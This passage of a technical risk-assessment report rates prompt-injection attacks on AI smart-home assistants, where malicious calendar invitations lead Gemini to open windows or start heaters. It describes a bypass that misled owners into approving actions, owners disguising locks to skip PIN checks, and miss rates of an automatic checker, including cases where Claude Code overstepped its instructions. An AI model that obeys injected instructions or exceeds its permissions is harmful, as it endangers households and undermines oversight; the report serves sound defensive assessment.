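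Confirmation requests must be rare enough that people still read them, because an owner who has to approve every lamp command will soon approve a request to unlock the door just as quickly.

Finally, the model must not control the wording of the confirmation request. A model that follows an instruction to open the window may also follow an instruction to describe the action as something else. Out-of-band confirmation prevents this by getting approval through a channel whose wording the model cannot control. For example, ordinary software could read the pending command and send a notification describing it to the owner's phone.

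SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reported that after Google's first fixes for the calendar attacks, attackers could still get users to approve device actions they had not understood. The security company told Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that it had mitigated the problem. An assessor should therefore examine what owners see or hear when approving an action, because a confirmation step may not protect them if they don't understand what they are approving.

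### From no check to a PIN

It is reasonable for a lamp to act without a check. Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reported that Google lets people use a phone's lock screen to control "non-sensitive" devices such as lights.

A "yes" in the conversation is the weakest form of approval, because the attacker's text is already in that conversation and the model may write the question. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect devices to Google Assistant, advises against using a yes-or-no question for security devices. It also describes how the device company's service can send back the pending setting, so that the assistant asks, for example, whether the user really wants the heat at 28 degrees. This helps only if the assistant repeats the setting accurately, which a language model under an attacker's influence might not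 do.

A system dialog is a box displayed by the phone or app, with text written by ordinary software. It can meet all the conditions above, but it may show a device name that someone else chose. If a former housemate renamed the door lock "hall lamp", the dialog would appear to be about a lamp. Showing the device type beside the name would prevent this.

A PIN adds a secret that the attacker doesn't have. Google's guide describes the sequence:

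1. The owner asks to unlock the door, and the assistant sends the command to the lock company's service.
2. The service refuses and replies that it needs a PIN.
3. The assistant asks the owner for the PIN and sends the command again with it.
4. The service checks the PIN and unlocks the door.

The service makes the final decision, so an attacker who controls everything the model writes still needs the PIN. A random guess at a four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and five different guesses have a 1 in 2,000 chance. The service can also stop accepting attempts after too many failures.

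A correct PIN shows that the right person answered, but not that they knew what they were approving. If the owner says or types the PIN in a conversation with a language model, the number might also stay in the session context or long-term memory, where a later injected instruction could use it. A separate keypad screen that names the action and keeps the PIN from the model would deal with both problems.

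A countdown with a cancel button gives the owner a short time to stop the action. Nassi and colleagues recommend it as a last resort for attacks that have got past every other defence. They leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it puts the burden on the user. The action goes ahead unless the owner cancels it, so a countdown fails when the owner is asleep or out, which is also when an open window would be most useful to a burglar. It is more useful when the owner is in the kitchen and the oven is about to start.

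### What Google Home and other systems require

Google requires companies to add certain checks before it will certify their devices. The table gives the rules in its guide.

| Action | Required check |
|---|---|
| Unlocking a door | PIN |
| Opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window | PIN |
| Disarming an alarm | PIN |
| Switching a camera on or off | PIN |
| Restarting or updating a router, or changing its network settings | PIN |
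| Changing the temperature of an air conditioner in Japan | Yes or no |
| Other actions, such as switching on a lamp or heater | None, but the company can add one |

These rules mainly guard against intruders and spying and do much less to prevent injury. They require no check on a heater in the bedroom of someone who cannot leave their bed, although that heater was rated at the strictest level in the ISO 26262 example. An assessor should therefore choose checks according to the harm a device could do in the home being assessed, even where Google requires none.

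Gemini has tighter limits on locks than Google Assistant. Google says that Gemini can't unlock a door, and that it opens the Google Home app or gives the user a link to the app instead. The user then presses a button there, outside the conversation that contains the attacker's text. The first version had similar limits. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quoted Google's warning that Gemini could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks and doors. Gemini could control heating, cooling and window coverings.

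In the calendar attack, a window opened after the user said "thanks", although Google's guide requires a PIN for windows. Perhaps the researchers' window was registered as another type of device, such as a blind, or its connection had never been certified. An assessor should test the actual device, because the written rule may not apply to it.

Owners can also remove the check themselves. Home Assistant, which is smart-home software, introduced a PIN for locks, doors and garage doors controlled through Google Assistant. In an old forum thread, *This action requires a security code*, one owner described getting around it by presenting the front-door lock to Google as a "cover", a category that includes blinds. The owner could then unlock the door by voice without a PIN, as before. According to *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, owners of the Homey home hub choose which devices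 need a PIN. Skaro's *Enabling and using doorlocks with Google Assistant* says that its lock connection doesn't require one by default.

People go to this trouble because the checks are inconvenient. The lock maker Nuki tells customers that Google Home no longer supports locking or unlocking by voice, and blames the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. On a forum for Wyze, another smart home device maker, a user named Joe wrote in *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks* that he used to unlock his house from the car as he pulled into the driveway. After losing that feature, he tried automatic unlocking based on his location, but found it unreliable. Automatic unlocking also removes the approval step, so blocking one action can push an owner towards a less careful arrangement.

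In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, on Google's Nest forum, community specialist moralesvicente advised one user to switch a watch back to Google Assistant, which could still control such devices. Households that move their speakers to Gemini for Home cannot switch back. In November 2026, Google announced a digital key that lets Android users open compatible front doors hands-free or by tapping their phone. The key restores some convenience without giving the assistant authority over the lock.

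### How people respond to approval requests

The best evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

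A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic also reported a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

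The decline may have occurred because people stop reading requests when they see too many, though tiredness or a wish to finish could also explain it. The testers also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with, but the difference still shows that people don't approve everything an assistant proposes.

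These percentages should not be applied directly to a home rating. "Unlock the front door?" is much easier to understand than a line of code, a request about a window is surprising when the owner has only asked about meetings, and the owner has a personal reason to refuse. But owners may be cooking, driving or half asleep, and few expect an attack through their calendar.

Suppose the model obeys 1% of injected instructions and each resulting action needs the owner's approval. The chance of success would fall from 1% to 0.86% if owners refused as rarely as the testers did, and to 0.05% if they refused 95% of the time. An assessor without evidence from a similar product should assume that requiring approval reduces the chance of success only slightly, especially if the assistant asks for approval many times a day.

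Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the program to stop asking before it runs shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. If a home assistant offers "don't ask again" for a door lock, many households will probably turn off the confirmation step.

### Barriers that do not depend on the owner

Google described five layers of defence for Gemini in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June:

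- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other content, and filter them out.
- Reminders placed around the content tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Software removes suspicious links and refuses to display external images.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
- A notice tells the user when Google has stopped an attack.

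In the calendar example, Gemini lists the three events it is about to delete, so the user can see what they are approving. Google does not say how many attacks the confirmations prevent. It says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure does not measure how often Gemini resists injected instructions.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that Google now runs confirmations, link checks and limits on combining tools as fixed rules in a central system. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Fixed rules are easier to rate because an attacker cannot argue for an exception. They can still fail if they rely on a user's approval and the user misunderstood what they were approving.

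#### Blocking commands after the assistant reads outside text

A simple way to apply Meta's Rule of Two is to block device commands once outside text has entered the session. Nassi and colleagues propose a version that stops the assistant from starting another agent after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. The rule has to cover the whole session. The researchers also suggest requiring confirmation for every tool after the first in a single response, but this alone would not have stopped the window attack, which took effect only after the owner's next message.

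A complete block is inconvenient, so asking for approval at that point is a reasonable compromise. The household would still see far fewer requests than if every command needed approval. As under the Rule of Two, stored text that an attacker could have influenced counts as outside text.

Nassi and colleagues also propose running each request twice, once with the outside data and once without it, and asking for confirmation if the results differ. The window command from the malicious invitation would appear only in the run with the outside data. But so would a legitimate command to warm the house before the first meeting, since the assistant can't know the time without reading the calendar. This method would therefore interrupt some of the most useful requests, and it would require more computing.

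#### Separating planning from outside text

Designers can also divide the work between two models. One model reads only the owner's request and writes the plan. The other reads the calendar but has no tools, and it can return only the type of information the plan requires, such as a time. If the owner asks to start the heater before the first meeting, the plan contains one calendar lookup and one heater command. An instruction in an event title cannot add a window command to that plan.

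An attacker could still create a false meeting at 3 a.m. to choose when the heater starts. The design limits which actions can happen, but it doesn't guarantee that their details are right. It also handles open-ended requests badly. If the owner says "deal with my invitations", the planner can't choose actions until something has read the invitations. The design also fails against delayed instructions if outside text reaches the planner before the owner's next request.

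#### Checking the tool call separately

Anthropic's replacement for permission requests is a second model that checks Claude Code's riskier tool calls. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text, so the attacker's words cannot reach it directly. In the household example, such a checker would receive a question about the week's events, a "thanks" and a command to open the window. Neither message asks for the window to be opened, so there would be good reason to block the command.

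Anthropic has tested this checker in several ways, using different versions.

| Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude Code overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the checker | 7% |

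Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A home assistant might likewise mistake an owner's earlier complaint about a stuffy room for permission to act.

The checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, a household that gave 30 commands a day would have about one legitimate command blocked every eight days. That would be a minor inconvenience, although an owner would be more annoyed if the blocked command was to turn on the heater on a freezing night.

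In the study of testers, the checker caught 937 of the 1,053 commands. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the total to 943, only six more. Human approval could add more in a home where requests were rare and easy to understand. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic checks on, but attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without them, so there was very little to prevent. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when its programming tool had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review,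 which might perform differently.

If a home assistant's checker achieved the same reduction, a 1% attack success rate would fall to about 0.3%. That would be useful, but a manufacturer with 10,000 customers whose assistants read the same malicious invitation should still expect about 30 open windows.

#### Narrow permissions

An assistant cannot open a window that it has no permission to control. Nassi and colleagues advise users to disable every agent they don't need, but also warn that most users are not security experts and may not understand the permissions they grant. Manufacturers should therefore start with few permissions and let owners add more. They can also split a permission, so that the assistant can lock a door but not unlock it, or turn a heater down but not up. The heater restriction would be dangerous in a home where cold is a greater threat than heat.

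If the owner removes a permission, they lose that feature completely, as Joe found in his driveway. Removing it protects the device only if the assistant cannot reach the device another way, such as through an outside service connected to the same lock or a household routine that opens the window as one of its steps.

### How much credit each barrier deserves

Most barriers make an attack less likely to succeed but don't reduce the harm if it does. Removing a permission or fitting a thermal cut-off also limits the worst possible harm, so the assessor can lower the impact rating as well. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a combination of defences would make their attacks "unlikely", but this is their judgment of the difficulty, not a measured success rate.

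The assessor should not add up the credit for several barriers, because one weakness can defeat more than one of them. For instance, a misleading question could get the owner's approval and also give an automatic checker apparent evidence of consent. The credits in the table are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Barrier | Credit in the rating | When the credit is lost |
|---|---|---|
| No check | None | Does not apply |
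| "Yes" in the conversation | Little | The model writes the question, or someone other than the owner can answer |
| Countdown with cancel | Little | Nobody is present and paying attention |
| System dialog | Moderate | It appears too often, or an outsider can change the device name it shows |
| PIN for a lock or window | Large | The PIN is off, the device is registered as another type, the model can reuse the PIN, or the owner cannot see what it will approve |
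| Filters for injected instructions | Only the reduction measured in a similar setting | The attacker adapts to the filter |
| Separate check of tool calls | Moderate | The checker reads the attacker's text or mistakes an earlier remark for consent |
| Blocking device commands after reading outside text | Large | Outside text survives in memory or stored events that the rule ignores |
| Planning without outside text | Large against added actions, little against false details | Outside text reaches the planner before a later request |
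| No permission to control the device | Full, for that device | Another service, app or routine can still operate it |

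## Rating the example with a threat and risk assessment

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a method from car security that rates an attack by how much harm it would do and how practical it would be. Nassi and colleagues adapted it to rate their attacks on Gemini. Their version rates the window attack critical, the highest possible rating, but this falls to medium if the developer adds five defences. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand, and several results depend on a single point.

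### What the researchers changed

Car makers assess cyber risks under the 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434. An assessor lists what needs protecting, works out how an attacker could damage it, and rates the impact and feasibility of each attack. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) point out in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard sets out the steps but does not define exactly what the ratings mean. Assessors therefore normally adapt it.

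The table compares the Gemini version with the standard. For feasibility, it uses the most detailed of the standard's three example approaches, which measures the effort an attack takes.

| | ISO/SAE 21434 | Gemini study |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Road users | Users of an assistant |
| Types of harm | Safety, financial, operational, privacy | The same four |
| Impact levels | Four, from negligible to severe | Five, from negligible to critical |
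| Factors in ease of attack | Time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity, equipment | The same five, plus user interaction |
| How the factors combine | Unequal points, added up | Scores from 0 to 3, averaged |
| Levels for ease of attack | Four | Five |
| Final rating | 1 to 5 | Six levels, from very low to critical |

The extra factor suits assistants, because an injected instruction usually has to wait for the user to ask something. Averaging equally weighted scores also has a precedent in HEAVENS, another method for cars that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe. But equal weighting changes how much each factor counts. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the standard's example values, in which an attack that takes up to six months gets 13 more points than one that takes up to a month, and a total of 25 is enough for the lowest feasibility rating. In the Gemini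 version, a step on any factor changes the average by the same amount.

### Impact

The assessor scores each type of harm separately, and the highest of the four scores becomes the impact.

| Level | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No loss | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight distress | Loss of non-sensitive data |
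| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Some effort to reverse | Significant distress, or a negligible effect on the home | Loss of the user's approximate location |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Significant effort to reverse | An effect on the home that could lead to something worse | Loss of important data, such as calendar events |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as control of an account | Threat to life | Loss of emails or passwords, or live recording of the user |

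The car standard takes its safety ratings from the injury classes in ISO 26262. The Gemini version adds mental distress but does not make clear how to rate a serious injury that is not life-threatening, such as a bad burn or a finger crushed in a window. An assessor rating a home should decide where such injuries belong before scoring anything, and "Severe" is the natural choice.

### Likelihood

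The assessor rates how practical the attack is by scoring each of six factors from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Server with a graphics processor, or special radio equipment | Cluster of graphics processors | Restricted tools, such as Pegasus spyware |
| Expertise | Basic computer skills | Computing degree or similar | Doctoral-level AI skills | A group of data scientists |
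| Window of opportunity | Any time | Often, such as at certain hours | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or public information | The user's email address | The user's password | How the assistant works internally |
| Preparation time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
| User interaction | None | A frequent action | An infrequent action | Extensive, such as supplying information |

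The mean of the six scores determines the likelihood level. Because every score is a whole number, each level corresponds to a range of totals.

| Likelihood | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 0.6 | 0 to 3 |
| Unlikely | 0.6 to below 1.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Moderately likely | 1.2 to below 1.8 | 8 to 10 |
| Likely | 1.8 to below 2.4 | 11 to 14 |
| Very likely | 2.4 to 3.0 | 15 to 18 |

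### The risk matrix

Nassi and colleagues describe risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, but both are named levels rather than numbers, so the assessor looks up the risk in a matrix.

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
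| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

In the bottom three rows, severe and critical impacts lead to the same risk. Once defences have made an attack moderately likely or less, a threat to life therefore gets the same rating as an open window. The top two rows differ only in their last two columns, so a defence that lowers an attack from very likely to likely changes the risk rating only if the impact is at least severe.

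### The window, the heater and the calendar

All three attacks start with an invitation and need the same effort. The attacker uses a laptop (3), has the skills of a computing graduate (2), can act at any time (3), knows the victim's email address (2) and prepares in less than a day (3). The victim only has to do something routine, such as asking about the week's events (2). The mean score is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2)/6 = 2.5, so the attacks are rated very likely.

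The risks differ because the impacts do. The Gemini study's boiler stands in for the household's heater.

| Attack | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the window | Negligible | Minor | Severe | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Turning on the boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | Moderate | High |
| Deleting a calendar event | Negligible | Minor | Negligible | Negligible | Minor | Medium |

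The window's risk is rated critical only because of privacy, since somebody could photograph the occupant through it. A burglar could also climb in, which makes the safety impact severe, but on safety alone the risk would be very high.

Combining the four types of harm differently would change this result. HEAVENS gives safety and financial harm ten times the weight of privacy and operational harm. By its formula, the worst possible privacy harm with no other harm gives an impact of 100/2,200, or 0.045, which is only moderate on its four-level scale. The worst possible safety harm alone gives 0.45, which is severe. EVITA, an older method for cars, doesn't combine the harms and instead keeps a separate risk for each type. If the Gemini study had done that, the risk from the window would have been critical for privacy, very high for safety, medium for operations and low for money. Those four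 ratings would be more useful than a single "critical" to an owner who worries more about burglary than about being photographed.

The window's financial score is also hard to defend. Nassi and colleagues count a possible burglary under safety but rate the financial loss as negligible. Stolen goods worth a few thousand dollars would make the loss severe. A higher financial score wouldn't change the overall rating here, but it could for a home that nobody can see into.

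The likelihood only just rates as "very likely", because its total of 15 is the lowest that qualifies. Breier and Hou cite an industry study by Greiner and colleagues, which found that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently and that the original method often gives inconsistent results. For example, in the calendar attack, the attacker can send an invitation at any hour, which supports a 3 for window of opportunity, but the invitation takes effect only when the owner talks to the assistant, which could justify a 2. With a 2, the total would be 14, and the risk for the physical window would fall to very high.

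The attack also rates as easy under the original car method. With that method's example values, the attacker gets 3 points for expertise, perhaps 3 for knowing the email address, and none for anything else. Any total up to 13 means high feasibility. If the assessor considers the impact severe, the highest of the standard's four levels, the risk is 5 out of 5. The example matrix in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) gives 4 for a major impact and 3 for a moderate one. The changes Nassi and colleagues made therefore contribute little to the window's high rating.

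### The 14 results

The table gives the published ratings, with the risk that would remain after the five defences.

| Outcome | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening windows | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Streaming video of the user | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing emails | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
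| Spreading a worm | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Likely | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing meeting titles | Severe | Very likely | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive speech | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
| Locating the user | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
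| Spam | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Downloading a file | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Very likely | Low | Very low |

Phishing is less likely than the rest because the victim has to hand over information, which reduces the user interaction score to 0 and the mean to 2.17.

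Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list has ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. The paper does not explain the figure, but most likely they counted the Zoom attack twice. Their results include one version that arrives by invitation and one by email, and counting both gives 11 out of 15, or 73%.

Two of the ratings also conflict with the rest of the paper. The safety impact of disinformation is minor in the text but negligible in the results. With a minor impact, the risk would be medium instead of low. The file download has a moderate safety impact but a minor overall impact, although the overall score should be the highest of the four impact scores. Correcting that would make its risk high, and 11 of the 14 threats (79%) would then be rated high or worse.

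The exact percentage matters little, because it depends on which attacks the researchers chose to include. Since 13 of the 14 attacks have the same likelihood, the ranking depends almost entirely on impact. Any outcome with at least a moderate impact was bound to be rated high or worse.

### How five defences lead to a medium risk

To estimate the residual risk, Nassi and colleagues assume that the developer combines several defenses. Context isolation gives each agent its own private working text. Control flow integrity blocks new agents and memory changes after the assistant reads outside data. Chaining prevention requires confirmation for each tool after the first in a response. Comparison runs are done with and without the outside data. Input and output checks apply fixed rules, such as looking for offensive words or for the @ sign used to call an agent.

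They then imagine what an attacker would need to get past these defences: a cluster of graphics processors (1), doctoral-level AI skills (1), detailed knowledge of how the defences work (0) and several months of preparation (0). The attacker could still act at any time (3), and the user would still only need to do something routine (2). The mean is (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/6 = 1.17, which is rated unlikely. The window's risk therefore falls to medium, although its impact is still critical.

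That mean is just under the limit of 1.2. If the attacker needed only one server instead of a cluster, the total would rise from 7 to 8, the attack would become moderately likely, and the window's risk would be high. The last two factors contribute 5 points however difficult the attack becomes, so the likelihood cannot fall below "unlikely", nor the window's risk below medium, unless a defence also changes one of those factors.

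The estimate also overstates how much the defences reduce the risk. Gemini already had context isolation when the window attack succeeded. The researchers also use the same six scores for all five types of attack, although they assign all five defences to attacks that start another agent and only chaining prevention to attacks that misuse the calendar's own tools. Chaining prevention would probably not have stopped the calendar deletion they demonstrated, because Gemini deleted the event in response to the user's next message. Without another defence, that attack should keep its original medium risk instead of falling to very low.

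### Testing the estimate against a real bypass

The bypass that SafeBreach reported in August 2025 used an ordinary message to a phone and a misleading request for approval. By then Google had blocked the original technique, and it failed every time researcher Or Yair tried it. The bypass gave him control of the window, boiler and lights again. It also let him save text in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule recurring actions, neither of which the first study had achieved.

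This is a rare chance to compare a residual risk estimate with a later attack. The table shows three ways to rescore the window attack. All three assume that the impact is still critical, that Yair needed only a laptop and phone, and that asking to hear new messages is as routine as asking about meetings.

| Factor | Estimate with defences | Discoverer, cautious score | Discoverer, generous score | Someone copying the attack |
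|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preparation time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.17 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Likelihood | Unlikely | Moderately likely | Likely | Very likely |
| Risk | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |

The estimate was right about the time required, since Paganini (2026) wrote in *Fake Context Alignment* that Yair spent months on the problem. It may also have been right about expertise, since Yair had co-written the original study and started with more experience than most attackers. But SafeBreach does not describe needing a cluster of graphics processors, and that difference alone raises the likelihood rating to "moderately likely".

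Knowledge is harder to score. Yair worked out how the check probably operated by trying different messages and watching the response. The cautious score counts what he learned as inside knowledge of the assistant. The generous score counts only what he needed at the start, a way to send the victim a message. It seems fairer, because anyone with a test account could learn the same things. A reasonable rating for the discoverer is therefore very high, two levels above the estimate.

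The last column applies a rule from Breier and Hou, who recommend rating an attack as carried out by someone copying a known method, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade. The rule doesn't suit Gemini, because Google had stopped the attack months before SafeBreach published it in June 2026, so anyone who copied it from the publication would have failed. The rule fits better for an assistant that people run on their own equipment and rarely update.

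The bypass shows how the estimate could go wrong. Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need specialised machine learning to defeat the defences, but misleading the user was easier. This was not a direct test of the estimate, because Google had not installed exactly the five defences on the list. Comparison runs, for example, might have caught the bypass.

Breier and Hou offer a more cautious rule for hardware attacks on cars. An assessor gives no credit for a component's resistance without evidence, and a description of the design does not count as evidence. Where the consequences are serious and someone has already published a comparable attack, they require results from tests on a representative product. The same rule would work well for assistants. It would have kept the window's rating at critical until Google or someone else had tested the new defences against attackers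 trying to get around them.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The method's main advantage is that its scoring can be checked. Nassi and colleagues published every score, so readers can see the errors and close calls above, and an assessor who disagrees with a score can change it and see the effect. The method also covers physical, financial and privacy harms together, which matters for an assistant that can both read emails and open windows.

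It can also reflect the circumstances of a particular home. For the ground-floor owner described earlier, the window's risk is critical. For the owner on the ninth floor, nobody can climb in or easily take photographs, so the impact is perhaps moderate. He must also respond to the invitation before it appears on his calendar, which lowers the user interaction score to 1 and the mean to 2.33. His risk is high, two levels lower than hers, even though both use the same product.

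The most serious omission is the attack success rate. The window attack is rated "very likely" whether the model follows 0.2% of injected instructions or nearly all of them. Adding success rate as a seventh factor would not fix this, because even if a model that almost never follows injected instructions scored 0, the mean would be 15/7, or 2.14, which is still "likely". The problem is averaging. An attacker has to get past every obstacle, so six easy ones don't make up for a seventh that stops the attack. An assessor should therefore report the measured success rate beside the TARA rating instead of including it in the average.

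Equal weights cause a similar problem with preparation time. An attack that takes most of a year but is as easy as possible in every other way has a mean of 2.5 and counts as very likely. The car standard would give it 19 points, which means medium feasibility.

The people who invented the attacks also rated them, and they wrote that they wanted to correct the industry's belief that such risks are low. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and most of the likelihood scores are easy to verify. The impact scores leave more room for opinion, as the window example shows. If two assessors scored separately and then compared results, they would find most of these disagreements.

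Finally, the method considers one victim at a time. Nassi and colleagues recognise that an attacker can send the same invitation to more people with almost no extra effort, but their scores don't reflect this. They rate the worm the same as a single theft of emails. EVITA raises the severity when an attack affects several vehicles, so severe injuries score 2 in one vehicle and 3 in several. A manufacturer could apply the same rule to homes. EVITA also adjusts safety risks for whether the driver could prevent an accident. A similar adjustment for homes would help to distinguish a healthy adult beside an overheating heater from a person who cannot leave their bed.

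### The example household, with and without confirmation

The Gemini study mentions door locks among the devices the assistant could control, but did not test one. If an assessor rated the household's lock the way the study rated the window, the safety impact would be severe because a burglar could enter. The privacy impact would be lower than the window's because nobody can take photographs through a closed door, even if it is unlocked. The lock's risk would therefore be very high and the window's critical, although most owners would consider an intruder worse than an open window. The table instead rates the lock's impact as critical because an intruder who meets the owner could threaten their life.

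Confirmation is difficult to score because the method has no factor for it, and the nearest is user interaction. If the owner must give an unusual approval or enter a PIN, that score falls from 2 to 1 or 0, and the mean falls from 2.5 to 2.33 or 2.17. Both means give a rating of "likely". The rating is the same whether the owner would refuse every suspicious request or approve them all without reading. If the assessor also lowers the knowledge score to 1 because the attacker needs a PIN, the mean is 2.0 and the attack is still rated "likely", although a guessed PIN would almost certainly be wrong.

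It makes more sense to rate the attack as if there were no confirmation, then lower the likelihood based on how good the check is. In the table, the likelihood stays the same for a "yes" in the conversation, drops one level for a system dialog, and drops two for a separate keypad screen that names the action and keeps the PIN from the model. These reductions are judgements based on the credit given to each barrier earlier, and the assessor should withdraw them if the check is misleading or easy to avoid.

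| Attacker's result | Impact | No confirmation, or "yes" in the conversation | System dialog | Separate keypad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar event deleted | Minor | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Lamp switched on | Moderate | High | High | Medium |
| Heater on, healthy adult at home | Moderate | High | High | Medium |
| Heater on, person who cannot leave their bed | Critical | Critical | Very high | High |
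| Ground-floor window open | Critical | Critical | Very high | High |
| Door unlocked | Critical | Critical | Very high | High |

A high rating for the lamp is implausible. It results from a safety scale that rates even a negligible effect on the home as moderate, the same level as significant distress. An assessor could reasonably rate the lamp's impact as minor, which would make its risk medium without confirmation and low with the keypad.

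An owner who looks only at the household's worst rating would miss the risk added by the lock, because the window is already rated critical. In the ninth-floor home, where the window's risk is only high, connecting a lock without confirmation would raise the worst rating to very high. The assessor should therefore keep the full list of ratings and compare it before and after each new device is added.

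Each row should also reflect the easiest route to its result, as the car standard suggests when several attacks lead to the same harm. If the owner changes the calendar to show only invitations she has answered, the invitation attack becomes harder. But her assistant also reads messages from strangers, and as long as that route is open and has no confirmation step, the window's rating stays critical.

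## Scoring the same flaw with CVSS and AIVSS

The car-derived method rated the window attack critical. The same attack scores 6.3 out of 10 (medium) under CVSS, or 7.9 (high) with an optional setting for physical injury. AIVSS, which adjusts CVSS scores for AI agents, gives it 9.0 (critical). All three scores depend on choices that an assessor can justify but not prove correct.

### How CVSS describes an attack

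FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, maintains the CVSS standard. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0. An assessor chooses a value for each of eleven base metrics. Five of them, the exploitability metrics, describe how an attack works.

| Metric | Question | Values, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
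| Attack Complexity (AC) | Must the attacker defeat a built-in security mechanism? | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | None, Present |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker have beforehand? | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must somebody other than the attacker take part? | None, Passive, Active |

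The other six metrics describe the damage. The assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the vulnerable system and then for any subsequent systems that the attack affects. Integrity matters most for a window because it covers unauthorised changes, while confidentiality covers leaked information and availability covers whether something still works.

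Base metrics describe the flaw wherever it occurs. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker knows the flaw perfectly and that the system has whatever configuration the attack needs, so the example household's open calendar setting does not affect the base score. An owner with a stricter setting can record it in the environmental metrics, which adapt the score to one user's circumstances. A threat metric adjusts the score for whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw, and supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

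### Where the assistant ends and the window begins

The vulnerable system is the assistant, because the flaw is in how its model treats text. In FIRST's example, a smart speaker and a database that serves only that speaker count as one system. But the household's window is a subsequent system if it also has a wall switch or its own app, since it then serves the owner directly and the assistant is just one way to operate it. The same applies to the lamp, heater and lock.

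If only the assistant could operate the window, it would count as part of the vulnerable system. The assessor would record the damage there, and the score would rise from 6.3 to 7.1, even though the window opens in the same way. CVSS gives more weight to damage inside the vulnerable system, which makes sense for a hacked server but has little to do with how dangerous an open window is.

### The window attack, metric by metric

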